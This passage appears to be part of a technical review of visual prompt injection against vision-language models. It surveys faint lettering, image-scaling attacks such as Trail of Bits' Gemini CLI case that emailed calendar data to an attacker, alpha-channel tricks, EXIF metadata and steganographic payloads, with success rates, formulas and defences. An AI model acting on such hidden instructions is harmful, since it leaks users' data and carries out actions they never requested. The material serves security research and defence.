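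The rate with regional colouring rose to 64% when the instruction began with an object-aware prefix. The software used GPT-4o to list the objects in the photo, and the prefix told the target model to ignore them. The colour, position and offset stayed the same, so the extra 23 percentage points came from the wording. The 41% rate without the prefix is the safer figure for comparing colouring methods.

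The ranking fits the idea that models pick up uniform differences. Regional colouring produces flat letters that all look alike, whereas pixel blending preserves the background's variation inside every letter. With the prefix, regional colouring worked 18% of the time at an offset of zero, 52% at 15 and 64% at 20. It presumably worked at zero because an even colour stands out against a surface with some texture. With local patch colouring in one region, brightening the letters by 5 never worked, brightening them by 10 worked 15% of the time and brightening them by 20 worked 19% of the time. Darkening them by 20 worked only 11% of the time.

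One of their examples shows how faint this is. The background patch has an average colour of (37, 36, 39) and the letter, after an offset of 20, is (57, 56, 59). The luminances are 0.0180 and 0.0401, so the contrast is

(0.0401 + 0.05) / (0.0180 + 0.05) ≈ 1.33,

or about 1.3 to 1, far below the required 4.5 to 1. The letter gives off more than twice as much light as its background, but both are so dark that reflected room light hides most of the difference.

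Nagaraja and colleagues describe their text as nearly invisible but report no test with human viewers. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025) tested a different kind of camouflage, but its results suggest caution about that description. In the study, 114 people viewed social media posts, some with camouflaged words, and recognised most of the harmful posts without any warning about hidden text. Four others, who knew to look for the words, found nearly all of them, so people see more when they suspect something is hidden.

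### Writing within a perturbation budget

A perturbation budget defines "faint" more precisely by limiting how much any pixel may change. Researchers normally apply such budgets to optimised noise. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Ruizhe Zhu applied the same budgets to ordinary lettering and compared it with noise.

Zhu tested the attack on Llava-Next-72B, an open model, using 500 photographs of cats and dogs resized to 672 by 672 pixels. The model had to pick the breed from four options, and without an attack it was right 91.0% of the time. The hidden text instructed it not to describe the image and to name a specific wrong breed. Zhu's program finds the part of the photo where the colour is most even and shifts every pixel in the letters by the maximum amount allowed. It can repeat the text in several places.

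To make the noise, Zhu used a smaller model, Llava-v1.6-vicuna-7B, as a surrogate. One version optimised the noise to change the surrogate's answer. The other optimised it to make the vision encoder, which both models share, represent the photo as the wrong breed. The table gives the best result for each approach, counting only answers that named the breed the attacker chose. The second column shows the contrast each budget would allow on a pure white background.

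| Budget | Contrast on white | Hidden text | Transferred noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.07 to 1 | 37.6% | 7.8% |
| 16/255 | 1.15 to 1 | 65.4% | 11.8% |
| 32/255 | 1.33 to 1 | 76.6% | 12.6% |

Hidden text did far better than noise at every budget and needed much less computing power. The comparison puts noise at a slight disadvantage, because Zhu didn't compute gradients on the 72-billion-parameter model itself, which would have taken a lot of computing power. An attacker who could do so might get better results. Unlike Nagaraja and colleagues, Zhu included a user request, but the attacker's answer was one of the options, so the model could follow the hidden text and still appear to answer the question.

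For small text, letter size mattered more than contrast. Eight copies of the text at font size 30 succeeded 37.6% of the time with a budget of 8/255, while eight copies at size 10 succeeded only 25.0% of the time with four times that budget. Very large letters also did worse at the lowest budget, because they covered parts of the photo that were less uniform. Four copies usually worked better than one, but eight were little better than four.

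Zhu chose such a large model because smaller ones, including a Llava model with 32 billion parameters, didn't follow the instruction in the tiger test described earlier. A harder instruction, to answer as if the tiger were a cat, worked only on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with success rates close to zero on LLaVA 1.6 models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

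Models no longer need to be as large to follow written instructions in an image. Qwen3.6-27B, which has well under half as many parameters as Zhu's target, usually made the attacker's tool call when Chen and colleagues used visible text to request that it start its response with the call. Training evidently matters as well as size, and using a small model no longer protects against written instructions.

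### Faint text in the Comet browser

In October 2025, the browser maker Brave showed that faint text could affect a real product. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, which has a built-in AI assistant. Users can ask the assistant about a screenshot of a web page. The attacker puts instructions on the page in faint light blue text on a yellow background. When a user takes a screenshot, Comet extracts the text and passes it to the language model without separating it from the user's question. The instructions can then direct the assistant to use its browser tools.

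Chaikin and Sahib don't give the exact colours, but the standard web colours "yellow" (255, 255, 0) and "lightblue" (173, 216, 230) show why the combination works. The contrast between them is only about 1.4 to 1, because blue light contributes little to luminance, and people rely mainly on differences in luminance to make out small letters. In the file, though, the blue values differ by 230 out of 255, which is a strong signal for software that reads each colour separately. Brave's text may well have been fainter, but the same principle applies.

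Comet isn't open source, so Chaikin and Sahib couldn't tell whether it used a separate OCR program. If it did, the OCR program read the faint letters and the language model received an ordinary string, as in any text injection. The case therefore proves that a commercial product acted on text its user could hardly see, but it doesn't prove that a vision encoder read that text. Brave demonstrated the attack but didn't publish a success rate. It reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published the details on 21 October.

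Brave found that another AI browser, Fellou, resisted hidden instructions to some extent but still treated visible text on web pages as trusted input. An attacker therefore didn't need to hide the instructions, as long as the user didn't read the page closely.

### Are newer models easier to fool with hidden text?

Attacks generally become less reliable as the text gets harder to see. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) tested this with text claiming that a picture was real or AI-generated. On two models built to detect AI-generated images, the success rate rose from 12.5% when the text was almost transparent to 34.3% when it was almost solid. Enlarging the letters from 2% to 10% of the scale used in the experiment raised the success rate from 22.7% to 36.6%.

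Surrounding text can make a faint instruction weaker still. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, tested four older open models on questions about passages printed in images. When they reduced the text's contrast, the models relied more on whatever still stood out and made more mistakes. A model reading an invoice printed in black would presumably rely more on the black text than on a pale instruction.

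Newer models read smaller text. In the test by Tang and Shin, GPT-4o became unreliable below 7.2 pixels and GPT-5 below 6.3, while most current models stayed reliable down to about 5. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra still got 27% of the characters right, compared with 11% for GPT-5. Services also shrink pictures less than they used to. When Vohra and Xu applied the size limit of earlier Claude models to Sonnet 5.5, the smallest letters it could read on the largest background grew from 12.0 to 21.3 pixels. An attacker can therefore expect models to read smaller text today than two years ago.

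Models differ in whether they obey faint text. IT-Online reports that an attack called InkJect got hidden instructions in images to work on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models, but gives no success rates. In the contrast tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the faintest text, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did not. Inability to read the text probably isn't the only reason. Claude Opus 4.7 also obeyed less often when the font was 24 pixels high than when the line filled the width of the page, even though current Claude models can read letters several times smaller than that. If a model is less likely to follow inconspicuous text even when it can read it, improving its reading helps an attacker little.

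## Can a person and a model see different pictures in one file?

An attacker can make a file that shows a person an ordinary photo but gives the model large, clear letters rather than faint text. This works because software can change the picture when it resizes the image or flattens its transparent pixels.

### How shrinking changes a picture

Suppose a service shrinks an image from 4096 by 4096 pixels to 1024 by 1024. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from every four-by-four block and ignores the other 15, so only 6.25% of the pixels reach the model. An attacker who knows which pixels the software copies can overwrite them with a different picture and leave the rest alone. A person viewing the full-size image may take the scattered changes for graininess, while the model receives only the attacker's picture.

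Engineers call the underlying problem aliasing. When software samples a pattern too coarsely to capture its detail, the samples can form a false pattern, and in a scaling attack the attacker chooses that false pattern. Aliasing is also why striped shirts sometimes shimmer on television.

Other scaling methods calculate each new pixel as a weighted average of the old pixels in a small window. The standard window is two pixels wide for bilinear scaling and four for bicubic. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give an upper limit for the share r of the original pixels that affect the result:

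r ≤ (σ_h σ_v) / (β_h β_v),

where σ is the width of the window, β is the factor by which the image shrinks, and h and v stand for horizontal and vertical. In the example, β is 4 in both directions, so bilinear scaling uses at most (2 × 2) / (4 × 4), or 25% of the pixels.

Bicubic scaling uses all 16 pixels of each block at this ratio, but weights them unequally. In OpenCV, a widely used image library, the four central pixels each have a weight of about 0.35, while the other twelve have weights between −0.06 and 0.01. The attacker can therefore still control the result mainly by changing a quarter of the pixels.

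Anti-aliasing closes this gap by widening the window as the image shrinks, so that every original pixel affects the result. Quiring and colleagues found that the Pillow library (version 6.0) did this for every method except nearest-neighbour, while OpenCV 4.1 and TensorFlow 1.14 used fixed windows for all the methods below except area scaling. The table applies their formula to images that shrink to 1024 pixels a side.

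| Method | Fixed window, from 4096 | Fixed window, from 8192 | Pillow, from either size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 6.25% | 1.6% | same as fixed |
| Bilinear | 25% | 6.25% | 100% |
| Bicubic | 100%, unequally | 25% | 100%, unequally |
| Area | 100%, equally | 100%, equally | 100%, equally |

The attacker chooses the size of the upload, so a larger image is an easy way to reduce the share of pixels that matter.

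Area scaling takes the average of each block. If the attacker turns one pixel white in a block of 16 black pixels, the average rises only from 0 to about 16 out of 255. Under nearest-neighbour scaling, that one pixel could make the result fully white. To put a different picture into the averages, the attacker has to change so much of the original that a person will see the new picture too.

### From sheep to wolf

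Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the attack against image classifiers in *Seeing is Not Believing*. One of their images, 672 by 224 pixels, looked like a sheep. A sample program from the machine-learning framework Caffe shrank it to 224 by 224, which produced a picture of a wolf, and labelled it "White Wolf". Baidu's cloud service labelled another sheep image "Grey Wolf", with a score of 0.94. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. These companies did not reveal how they resized images, but few methods and sizes are common, so Xiao and colleagues could find the right combination by trial and error.

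In these attacks the classifier makes no mistake, since it correctly identifies the picture it receives. The attacker doesn't need its weights either. Given a source image S and a target T, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that solves

minimise ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε.

The condition requires every pixel of the shrunken image to be within ε of the target. This ε is different from a perturbation budget, which limits the change to the original image. Scaling consists only of weighted sums, so a standard solver can handle the problem one row or column at a time.

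Quiring and colleagues tested how well the changes stay hidden. They paired 600 photographs with target images, using scaling factors from 2 to 10, and showed a selection of the results to 36 people. Under the fixed windows of OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most attack images at factors above 5. Under Pillow's widened bilinear and bicubic windows, the solver could usually produce the target, but participants always spotted it in the full-size image. Two attacks designed specifically for area scaling also left obvious traces.

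Quiring and colleagues proposed a filter for systems that have to keep a vulnerable scaler. It replaces every pixel the scaler will read with the median of that pixel's neighbours. The filter stopped all the standard attacks and restored the classifier's original answer in at least 99.6% of cases. An adaptive attacker could defeat it only by changing so many pixels that people noticed.

Large input limits now make the attack harder. Claude's service allows a long side of up to 2,576 pixels, so a fivefold reduction would need an image almost 13,000 pixels wide. But an application built on a model may shrink an upload much further before sending it to the model.

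### Hidden instructions in Google's products

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, used scaling for prompt injection by making an instruction appear in the shrunken image. This is easier than turning a sheep into a wolf, because the attacker only has to produce letters that stand out from their background, not a whole photograph.

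The attack worked on these products:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent
- Vertex AI Studio, with a Gemini model behind it
- Gemini's web interface and its API
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI agent from another company

Trail of Bits does not report model versions or success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack was possible in all these products but not how reliably it worked.

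The researchers first had to identify each product's scaling method. Even two versions of bicubic scaling can differ in how they align pixels or treat edges, and an image prepared for one may fail on the other. To identify the method, they used test images with checkerboards, concentric circles, stripes and slanted edges. Each scaler distorts these patterns differently, for example by adding halos, blur or false bands, and the researchers could usually identify the method and the library from the distortions.

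Trail of Bits also released Anamorpher, an open-source tool that prepares images for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. Its bicubic attack starts from a picture with large dark areas. The tool changes the pixels that bicubic scaling weights most heavily, so that the dark background turns red when the image shrinks, and leaves the pixels under the letters mostly unchanged. The smaller image has black text on red, with far more contrast than anything visible at full size.

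*Chameleon* (2025) describes a later attack that adjusts its images automatically and needs only access to a model's API. The paper reports success rates of 87% to 91% with about 13 to 16 calls per attack, so an attacker may not need much manual work.

In the most serious demonstration, the attacker stole calendar data through Gemini CLI. The user had connected Zapier, a service that links apps, and the default setup let Gemini CLI run Zapier's tools without asking for approval. The user then uploaded a harmless-looking image, which Gemini CLI didn't preview. The model followed the image's hidden instruction and used Zapier to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. Vertex AI Studio did display the image, but at full size, so the user still couldn't see what the model received.

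According to AllMind's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a short news summary, Google acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a vulnerability in its default configuration, because the user has to override safety settings first. This is compatible with Trail of Bits' account, in which the risky setting came with Zapier's default setup rather than Google's. But the setting only explains why the tool ran without confirmation. Without it, the hidden text would still have reached the model and could have distorted its answer.

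Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the dimensions of uploads rather than downscale images. If a product has to transform an image, it should show the user exactly what the model will receive, even on the command line. Text in an image should never be able to start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. Thinkst's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), a listing for a Black Hat Europe talk on the attack, extends the concern to other conversions, including audio processing and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

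Trail of Bits also warns against relying on a less vulnerable scaling method, whereas Quiring and colleagues recommended area scaling. Area scaling works well against attacks that hide a picture in a few heavily weighted pixels, but it does not help if the letters are part of the picture's coarse structure.

### Text that appears as the picture shrinks

An ordinary photograph loses detail when it shrinks but keeps its broad areas of light and dark. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, use those areas to form letters. They start with an image generator and an add-on called ControlNet, which makes the scene follow a given shape. The scenes have busy textures, such as a snowy forest or a wicker basket full of coffee beans. The texture distracts from the letters at full size but averages out in a small copy,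 leaving the letters visible.

Zhao and colleagues improved the generator in rounds. In each round it produced 5,000 images, and Qwen2.5-VL, the surrogate, tried to read the text in each one at 512 by 512 pixels and again at 64 by 64. Only images whose text it could read at the small size but not at the large one went into the next round of training. The share that passed rose from 30% of the first batch to 65% of the third. A fourth round of training made the attack less effective, so the main results come from the third.

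Zhao and colleagues combined 30 short payloads, such as a two-word command to click a delete button, with 10 scenes. They fixed these 300 images before showing them to any target model, then asked each model to describe the image and any text in it. An attack counted as successful only if the model missed the payload at 512 pixels and reported it after the reduction. The figures therefore measure whether models can read the payload when asked about text, not whether they obey it.

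| Model | Success at 64 pixels | Success at 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.33% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.67% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 62.67% | 17.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.33% | 7.0% |
| Average | 58.75% | 17.68% |

The average fell further, to 6.85% at 224 pixels and 5.60% at 336. Part of this drop follows from the definition of success, since text that a model can read at 336 pixels is often legible at 512 too, which counts as a failure. All the images also started at 512 pixels, so the test can't separate the effect of how much an image shrank from the effect of its final size. Either way, the attack needs the image to be shrunk to close to thumbnail size. Zhao and colleagues call the 64-pixel setting a stress test and don't assume that deployed models use it.

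QR-Monster, an existing ControlNet model for hiding patterns in pictures, reached 41.08% at 64 pixels without the special training, so an attacker could get much of the effect from a ready-made tool. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that people can't see the letters, and someone who squints or steps back from the screen may well read them.

### Noticing the text and acting on it

Zhao and colleagues also tested two agents on web pages containing the images. One column of each page held ordinary form controls and ten elements controlled by the attacker, and the other held the image. The researchers told the agents to look for hidden text and then use the controls on the page, which is far more help than an attacker could normally expect.

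Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of runs but took an action that served the attacker in 4.00%. With the baseline images, the rates were 37.33% and 2.33%. GPT-4o detected the instruction in 30.33% of runs and acted on it or on something related in 3.67%, compared with 12.67% and 1.67% for the baseline. If each rate covers all 300 images, Gemini took 12 harmful actions, compared with 7 for the baseline, which is too few to show much about how the images affect behaviour.

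The page displayed the image at its full 512 pixels, so it is also unclear why the agents could read the text. Their software may have shrunk the screenshots, or the instruction to look for hidden text may have been enough.

### Comparing several sizes

Common image filters had almost no effect on the attack. On 100 images shown to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and 67% to 69% of the time with area scaling, a median filter, JPEG compression, blurring or random masking. Area scaling and median filtering resemble the defences that worked for Quiring and colleagues. Their failure here fits the explanation that the letters are part of the image's coarse structure, which these filters are meant to preserve.

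Zhao and colleagues therefore built ScaleGuard, which compares the text a model reads from an image at different sizes. It takes the 512-pixel image and nine smaller versions, made with three scaling methods at 256, 128 and 64 pixels. If the same text keeps appearing in the small versions but not in the large one, ScaleGuard rejects the image. In a test with 70 attack images, ScaleGuard reduced the attacks' success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%.

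The attackers then got access to the detector and retrained their generator on images it had missed. On 40 new images, ScaleGuard still reduced the attack's success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. The attackers adapted only once, and a determined attacker could continue.

ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 clean images in the first test or the 40 in the second. With only 70 images, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. A model also has to read each upload ten times, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how long that takes.

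The success rates depend heavily on the judge. The main judge accepted partial matches with the payload. Under a second judge that required an exact match, only 15.7% of the undefended attacks succeeded in the first test, and ScaleGuard still reduced that to 5.7%. Many of the original successes were evidently incomplete readings of the payload.

### How transparency hides a picture

An alpha channel allows a similar deception without any scaling. When a program displays a partly transparent pixel, it mixes the stored colour with the background:

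displayed value = α × stored value + (1 − α) × background,

where α runs from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for fully opaque. Take two pixels on a white page, which has the value 255. The first has a stored value of 130 and an α of 0.2, so it displays as 26 + 204 = 230. The second has a stored value of 5 and an α of 0.1, so it displays as 0.5 + 229.5 = 230. A person sees two identical light grey pixels. Software that discards the alpha channel passes 130 and 5 to the model, a difference large enough to draw clear letters.

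The deception depends on the background. The next table shows the same two pixels in different programs, using the background values that Xia and Chen (2025) measured in *AlphaDog*.

| Where the image appears | Stored 130, α = 0.2 | Stored 5, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| White web page (255) | 230 | 230 |
| Preview on a Mac (150) | 146 | 136 |
| Photos on Windows 10 (64) | 77 | 58 |
| Model that drops alpha | 130 | 5 |

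In the Windows program, the hidden picture would show through. Xia and Chen reduce the problem by keeping the hidden picture very dark. On a scale from 0 to 1, let v be the brightness that a person should see on white and h the hidden brightness. The attacker then needs

α = (1 − v) / (1 − h).

Since α can't exceed 1, the hidden picture must be at least as dark as the visible one at every point. Xia and Chen keep h at or below 0.2 (51 on the scale of 255) and v at or above 0.2. For a visible grey of 230, hidden values of 0 and 51 would differ by only about 5 levels in the Windows program, compared with 19 in the example above.

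The trick works only for shades of grey, because α mixes all three colours with the background in the same proportion and can't turn a red area into a green one. An attacker can still use a grey part of a colour photo, such as the number on a speed-limit sign.

### What the transparency tests found

Xia and Chen examined 80 open-source vision programs and 20 commercial services, and found that 98 of the 100 discarded the alpha channel. The exceptions were Google's Bard, which blended the image onto black, and the Google Cloud Vision API, which used white. Their 6,500 attack images succeeded every time on programs that accepted the file format. This success rate follows almost automatically from the method, since the software receives a clean copy of the hidden picture. The count of 98 is more informative because it shows how many developers had ignored transparency.

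In one example, ChatGPT-4 Vision read a sign as 75 miles per hour where people saw 20. Amazon's Rekognition identified a portrait of Joe Biden as Barack Obama with 99.9% confidence. Bard reported a dislocation in an X-ray that looked healthy to people, even though it blends images onto black. The attack presumably still worked because Xia and Chen also made images for systems that add a background. Twenty volunteers noticed nothing unusual in the attack images they saw, but the group was small and the images were designed for white backgrounds.

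McKee and Noever (2024) described the trick earlier, in *Transparency Attacks*. They used a numerical search to find the alpha values that Xia and Chen later calculated directly. They deceived a range of captioning programs and classifiers, as well as the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Vision and Midjourney 6. They present individual demonstrations and give no overall success rate, though they describe the rate as low when the viewer's background is not light.

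One of their examples is closer to prompt injection than a false road sign is. GPT-4 Vision read hidden words from the stored pixels, so it could have read a hidden instruction the same way. In another example, a person saw an aeroplane in an image whose stored pixels contained the Ferrari horse. When McKee and Noever told an image-editing model to make the horse blue, it edited the horse.

They also showed how the trick could corrupt training data. They trained a small classifier on two sets of aeroplane pictures that looked the same to people, but one set contained a hidden mushroom cloud. The classifier told the two sets apart with 100% accuracy. Someone who checked the training pictures on a white background would not have known what the classifier had learned.

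A follow-up, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), repeated the attack on the February 2024 versions of Gemini and GPT-4 Vision. Gemini described a hidden mushroom cloud where people saw a motorway, and GPT-4 Vision described a falling share price where people saw a rising one. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the method to video. The video attack works only if the player applies transparency and the detector discards it, and only on grey footage or grey areas.

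### Detecting and flattening hidden layers

Xia and Chen's detector uses the fact that the hidden picture has to be darker than the visible one. It separates the stored pixels from the alpha channel, blends the image onto all 256 possible greys, and compares the range of brightness in each result with that of the stored pixels. It reports an attack if the two ranges overlap by less than 5% for any grey. The detector classified 1,000 harmless PNG files and 1,000 attack images without error. An attacker could increase the overlap to avoid detection, but the hidden picture would then begin to show on a white page.

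Google, Amazon and Microsoft responded when Xia and Chen told them about the problem, and Microsoft considered the finding for a bug bounty. How their current services treat transparency is still an open question. Xia and Chen's list describes the services around January 2024, and the other tests of chat models date from the same winter, before any of today's leading models were released. At that time, treatment varied even within Google, where Bard added a black background while the API for Gemini Pro Vision dropped the alpha channel. A developer can check a service by giving the model a harmless image that spells one word in its stored pixels and another when blended onto white, then asking which word it reads.

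Flattening an image onto white matches what a user sees on a white page, but not always on other backgrounds. Black letters on a transparent background disappear on a black page, but a service that flattens the same file onto white gives the model legible text. No single background colour matches every screen, so the product has to flatten the image once, show the user that version, and send the same pixels to the model.

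## Do EXIF fields and hidden bits reach the model?

An attacker can also hide an instruction in the text that image files store alongside the pixels. Cameras and phones write EXIF metadata, such as the date, place and camera model. News agencies fill in IPTC fields with captions, keywords and credits. XMP, a format from Adobe, can hold much the same information plus an editing history, and PNG files have text chunks, each with a keyword and some text. Instructions can also go outside the image data, in the file name or, on a web page, in the alt text that screen readers read aloud. Space is rarely a problem, since the EXIF block of a JPEG can hold about 64 kilobytes, or some 10,000 English words.

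None of this text reaches a vision encoder, which receives only colour values. The encoder in LLaVA 1.0 takes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them and has no input for a comment or a file name. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Images and vision*, the company's models don't process original file names or metadata. Anthropic says the same about Claude.

One EXIF field can affect the model's input without containing any words. Phones often save a photo sideways and add a field specifying how to rotate it for display. If the software that prepares images for the model ignores this field, the model receives a sideways picture while a person sees an upright one. Vulners' *CVE-2026-12491*, an entry in a vulnerability database, describes a flaw of this kind in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. vLLM also mishandled transparency data. Rotation alone doesn't hide text well,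 since a person can still read it sideways.

### How a field gets into the prompt

A metadata payload works only if other software turns it into text for the language model. Suppose a photo archive lets its staff ask a model questions about its pictures. The attacker writes an instruction into a photo's description field and submits the photo. The archive's software copies the photo's metadata fields as text into a search index. When an employee asks a question that matches this text, the software adds it to the prompt. The model then receives the attacker's instruction as if someone had typed it, perhaps without the picture.

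ractogateway, a Python library for building such systems, contains the copying step. Its image reader turns a file into a text document that lists the picture's size, format and EXIF tags. The reader includes EXIF data by default and leaves the pixels out of the document, so a developer who wants the model to see the picture has to send it separately.

An agent can also fetch the text itself. If a user asks it to sort photos by date, the agent may run ExifTool, a widely used program that prints metadata. Unless the agent requests only the date, the output will also include the comment field, and all of it goes back to the model as a tool result. A browser agent that reads a page's HTML instead of a screenshot also receives the alt text.

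There is little good evidence of real attacks through either EXIF fields or hidden bits. Ractogateway's code shows that developers do copy metadata into text, but not that anyone has exploited this. There seem to be no published success rates for EXIF instructions on current models.

One well-documented recent attack through metadata targets ExifTool rather than a language model. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, traced the flaw (CVE-2026-3102) to a macOS function that built a system command without cleaning one of its inputs, a date value. An attacker could put a command in a photo's date field, and ExifTool would run it. Kaspersky's *The ExifTool vulnerability* adds that ExifTool often runs automatically inside other programs. Programmers can fix such a flaw by cleaning the value before it reaches the command, but they can't do the same for a sentence addressed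 to a language model, for the reason David C gives.

### What changes once the text is copied

Once software has copied the EXIF field into the prompt, the attack is an ordinary text injection, as it is after a separate OCR step. This helps the attacker because models are more likely to follow typed instructions than text in images, but it also lets the developer check the string.

Removing metadata also takes little computation. Without calling a model, a program can apply the rotation, copy the pixels into a new file and leave out everything else. The copy loses the date and place that photo albums use, the photographer's credit, and provenance records such as Content Credentials, which are signed statements of how an image was made and edited. Alt text is harder to give up because it may be the only description of a chart that a text-based agent receives. Deleting it from the page itself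 would also harm blind users.

A developer can avoid most of these losses by keeping the original file and giving the model a stripped copy. If the model needs the date, the software can read that field, check that it contains a valid date and pass on only the date. Captions and alt text can't be checked so simply because they can contain any sentence.

### Writing in the lowest bits

Stripping metadata doesn't remove a message from the pixels themselves. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside harmless-looking data, and its simplest form for images uses the least significant bit (LSB) of each colour value. A computer stores a value from 0 to 255 as eight bits, the last of which is worth only 1. To hide a message bit m, which is 0 or 1, the sender replaces the colour value v with

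v′ = v − (v mod 2) + m.

A value of 130 stays 130 if the hidden bit m is 0 and becomes 131 if m is 1. At eight bits per letter, the word "Cat" takes 24 colour values, or eight pixels, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels can hold 18,816 characters. No value changes by more than 1 in 255, and about half don't change.

To recover the text, a program needs the message's starting point, the order in which to read the pixels and colours, and the number of bits per letter. A vision encoder has no component that applies these rules. Its training rewards features that help connect pictures with words, and the last bit of a pixel in a photograph doesn't help because it is practically random. The hidden bit is also hard to extract for a network that begins by adding up weighted colour values, because the bit doesn't rise or fall with brightness. For example, a colour value of 130 stands for 0, 131 for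 1 and 132 for 0.

Combining many pixels helps an encoder pick up faint lettering, but not an LSB message. The message raises some pixel values by 1 and lowers others by 1, so the changes nearly cancel out over a whole patch.

Networks can be trained to read a hidden code, but even trained networks often fail with whole sentences. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stego Battlefield*, tested five more advanced methods of hiding text, each with its own decoder. The best recovered the exact message in 98.3% of cases on one set of images and 92.0% on another. Two methods never recovered a message exactly and got 21% to 30% of the bits wrong.

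### Why the bits rarely survive

Suppose a service halves an image's width and height by averaging each block of four pixels. A block with the values 130, 131, 131 and 130 hides the bits 0, 1, 1 and 0 in its least significant bits (LSBs). The software replaces all four values with their average, 130.5, rounded to a whole number, so the hidden bits are lost. JPEG compression does similar damage by rounding the strength of each pattern in an eight-by-eight block, which often changes pixel values by more than 1. *Odysseus* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes LSB data as irretrievable after JPEG compression. Sun and colleagues found that some sturdier codes could survive a social network's compression if their designers had simulated that compression during training.

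Neither kind of damage is certain, however. A PNG stores its pixels exactly, and services don't resize every image. Under OpenAI's default settings for GPT-5.5, an image can have up to 10,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so a 3200 by 3200 PNG keeps its full size. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide from the time of Claude 3.5, gives a limit of 1092 by 1092 pixels for square images. The hidden bits in a small PNG could therefore reach the encoder intact, and the main obstacle would be that the model can't decode them.

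### Did "Invisible Injections" show decoding?

*Invisible Injections* (Pathade, 2025) reports that VLMs extract and follow steganographic prompts. Pathade hid 200 prompts, 40 of them harmless controls, in photographs and documents. Hiding prompts in the lowest bits of pixel values, with up to three bits per value in busy areas, had a success rate of 18.9%. The rate was 22.7% for changing the frequency patterns that JPEG works with, 31.8% for a neural network trained to hide messages, and 24.3% for a combination of all three. Among commercial models, success rates ranged from 14.8% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 18.3% on Gemini Pro Vision. Among open models, they ranged from 28.4% on BLIP-2 to 36.8% on MiniGPT-4.

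The LSB result is hard to explain as decoding. Pathade's program scatters the bits over the image in an order derived from a secret key, and nothing in the paper suggests that the models received the key. Without it, even software written to read the lowest bits would produce gibberish.

The definition of success is loose enough that false positives could explain the results more simply. Pathade looked for signs of the hidden prompt using keyword matching and a measure of similarity in meaning, and the lowest of three grades of success was a "subtle influence detectable through careful analysis". The paper doesn't say how many successes fell into each grade. If no model ever followed a hidden prompt, the reported success rate would equal the judge's false-positive rate, by the formula for judge error given earlier.

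Pathade could have ruled this out by putting random bits into the same pictures and scoring the answers in the same way, but reports no such control. The harmless prompts produced a rate of only 2.1%, which Pathade takes as evidence that the effect is real. But those prompts had different keywords to match, so their rate doesn't show how often the judge would have found an attack prompt that wasn't there.

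The LSB method also still had an 11.2% success rate after three rounds of compression, noise and scaling, which should have destroyed the message. Noise alone would ruin the lowest bits. If software adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, a typical strength in Pathade's tests, and rounds the result, each lowest bit keeps its value with a probability of about 0.50, no better than chance.

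It would also be surprising if models followed instructions in a code they were never trained to read more often than instructions in words they can read. Yet the reported success rate for plain words printed on the image was only 8.2%, a third of the rate for the combined hidden method. The best faint lettering that Nagaraja and colleagues tested did far better than either, although the tasks differed.

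Other details are inconsistent. The combined method mixes three versions of the picture, with weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 for natural images. A change of 1 in the LSB version shrinks to 0.45 in the mixture and disappears in rounding, unless the other versions also change the same pixel. Human viewers in the test identified the altered images 54.2% of the time. Pathade calls this indistinguishable from guessing, although the reported 95% confidence interval, 51.4% to 57.0%, excludes 50%.

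Prompts of 5 to 10 tokens succeeded 31.2% of the time, and those of 26 to 30 tokens 9.4%. This is compatible with a real effect, since longer messages may be harder to recover, but an answer is also more likely to resemble a short, general instruction by chance than a long, specific one. The neural method may have influenced some open models, since Pathade describes training it against features of the target models. It would then be a form of optimised noise rather than a code that the model decodes.

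A convincing test would hide a random string and ask the model to write it out. Pathade reports no such test, so the study doesn't show that any VLM decoded a hidden message. Practical guides, including Schneider's *Multimodal prompt injection*, have nonetheless begun to present the technique as established.

### Messages that the prompt gives away

*Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher success rates for jailbreaks with LSB images, over 90% on GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) and Gemini 1.5 Pro. However, the typed prompt also included the hidden message in coded form, in case the model couldn't access the image. In one of the printed responses, an InternVL model with 8 billion parameters states that it used the typed version because it couldn't access the image. Success fell to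 4% when Wang and colleagues removed the hidden bits, but they removed the special prompt at the same time, so it's unclear which of the two mattered.

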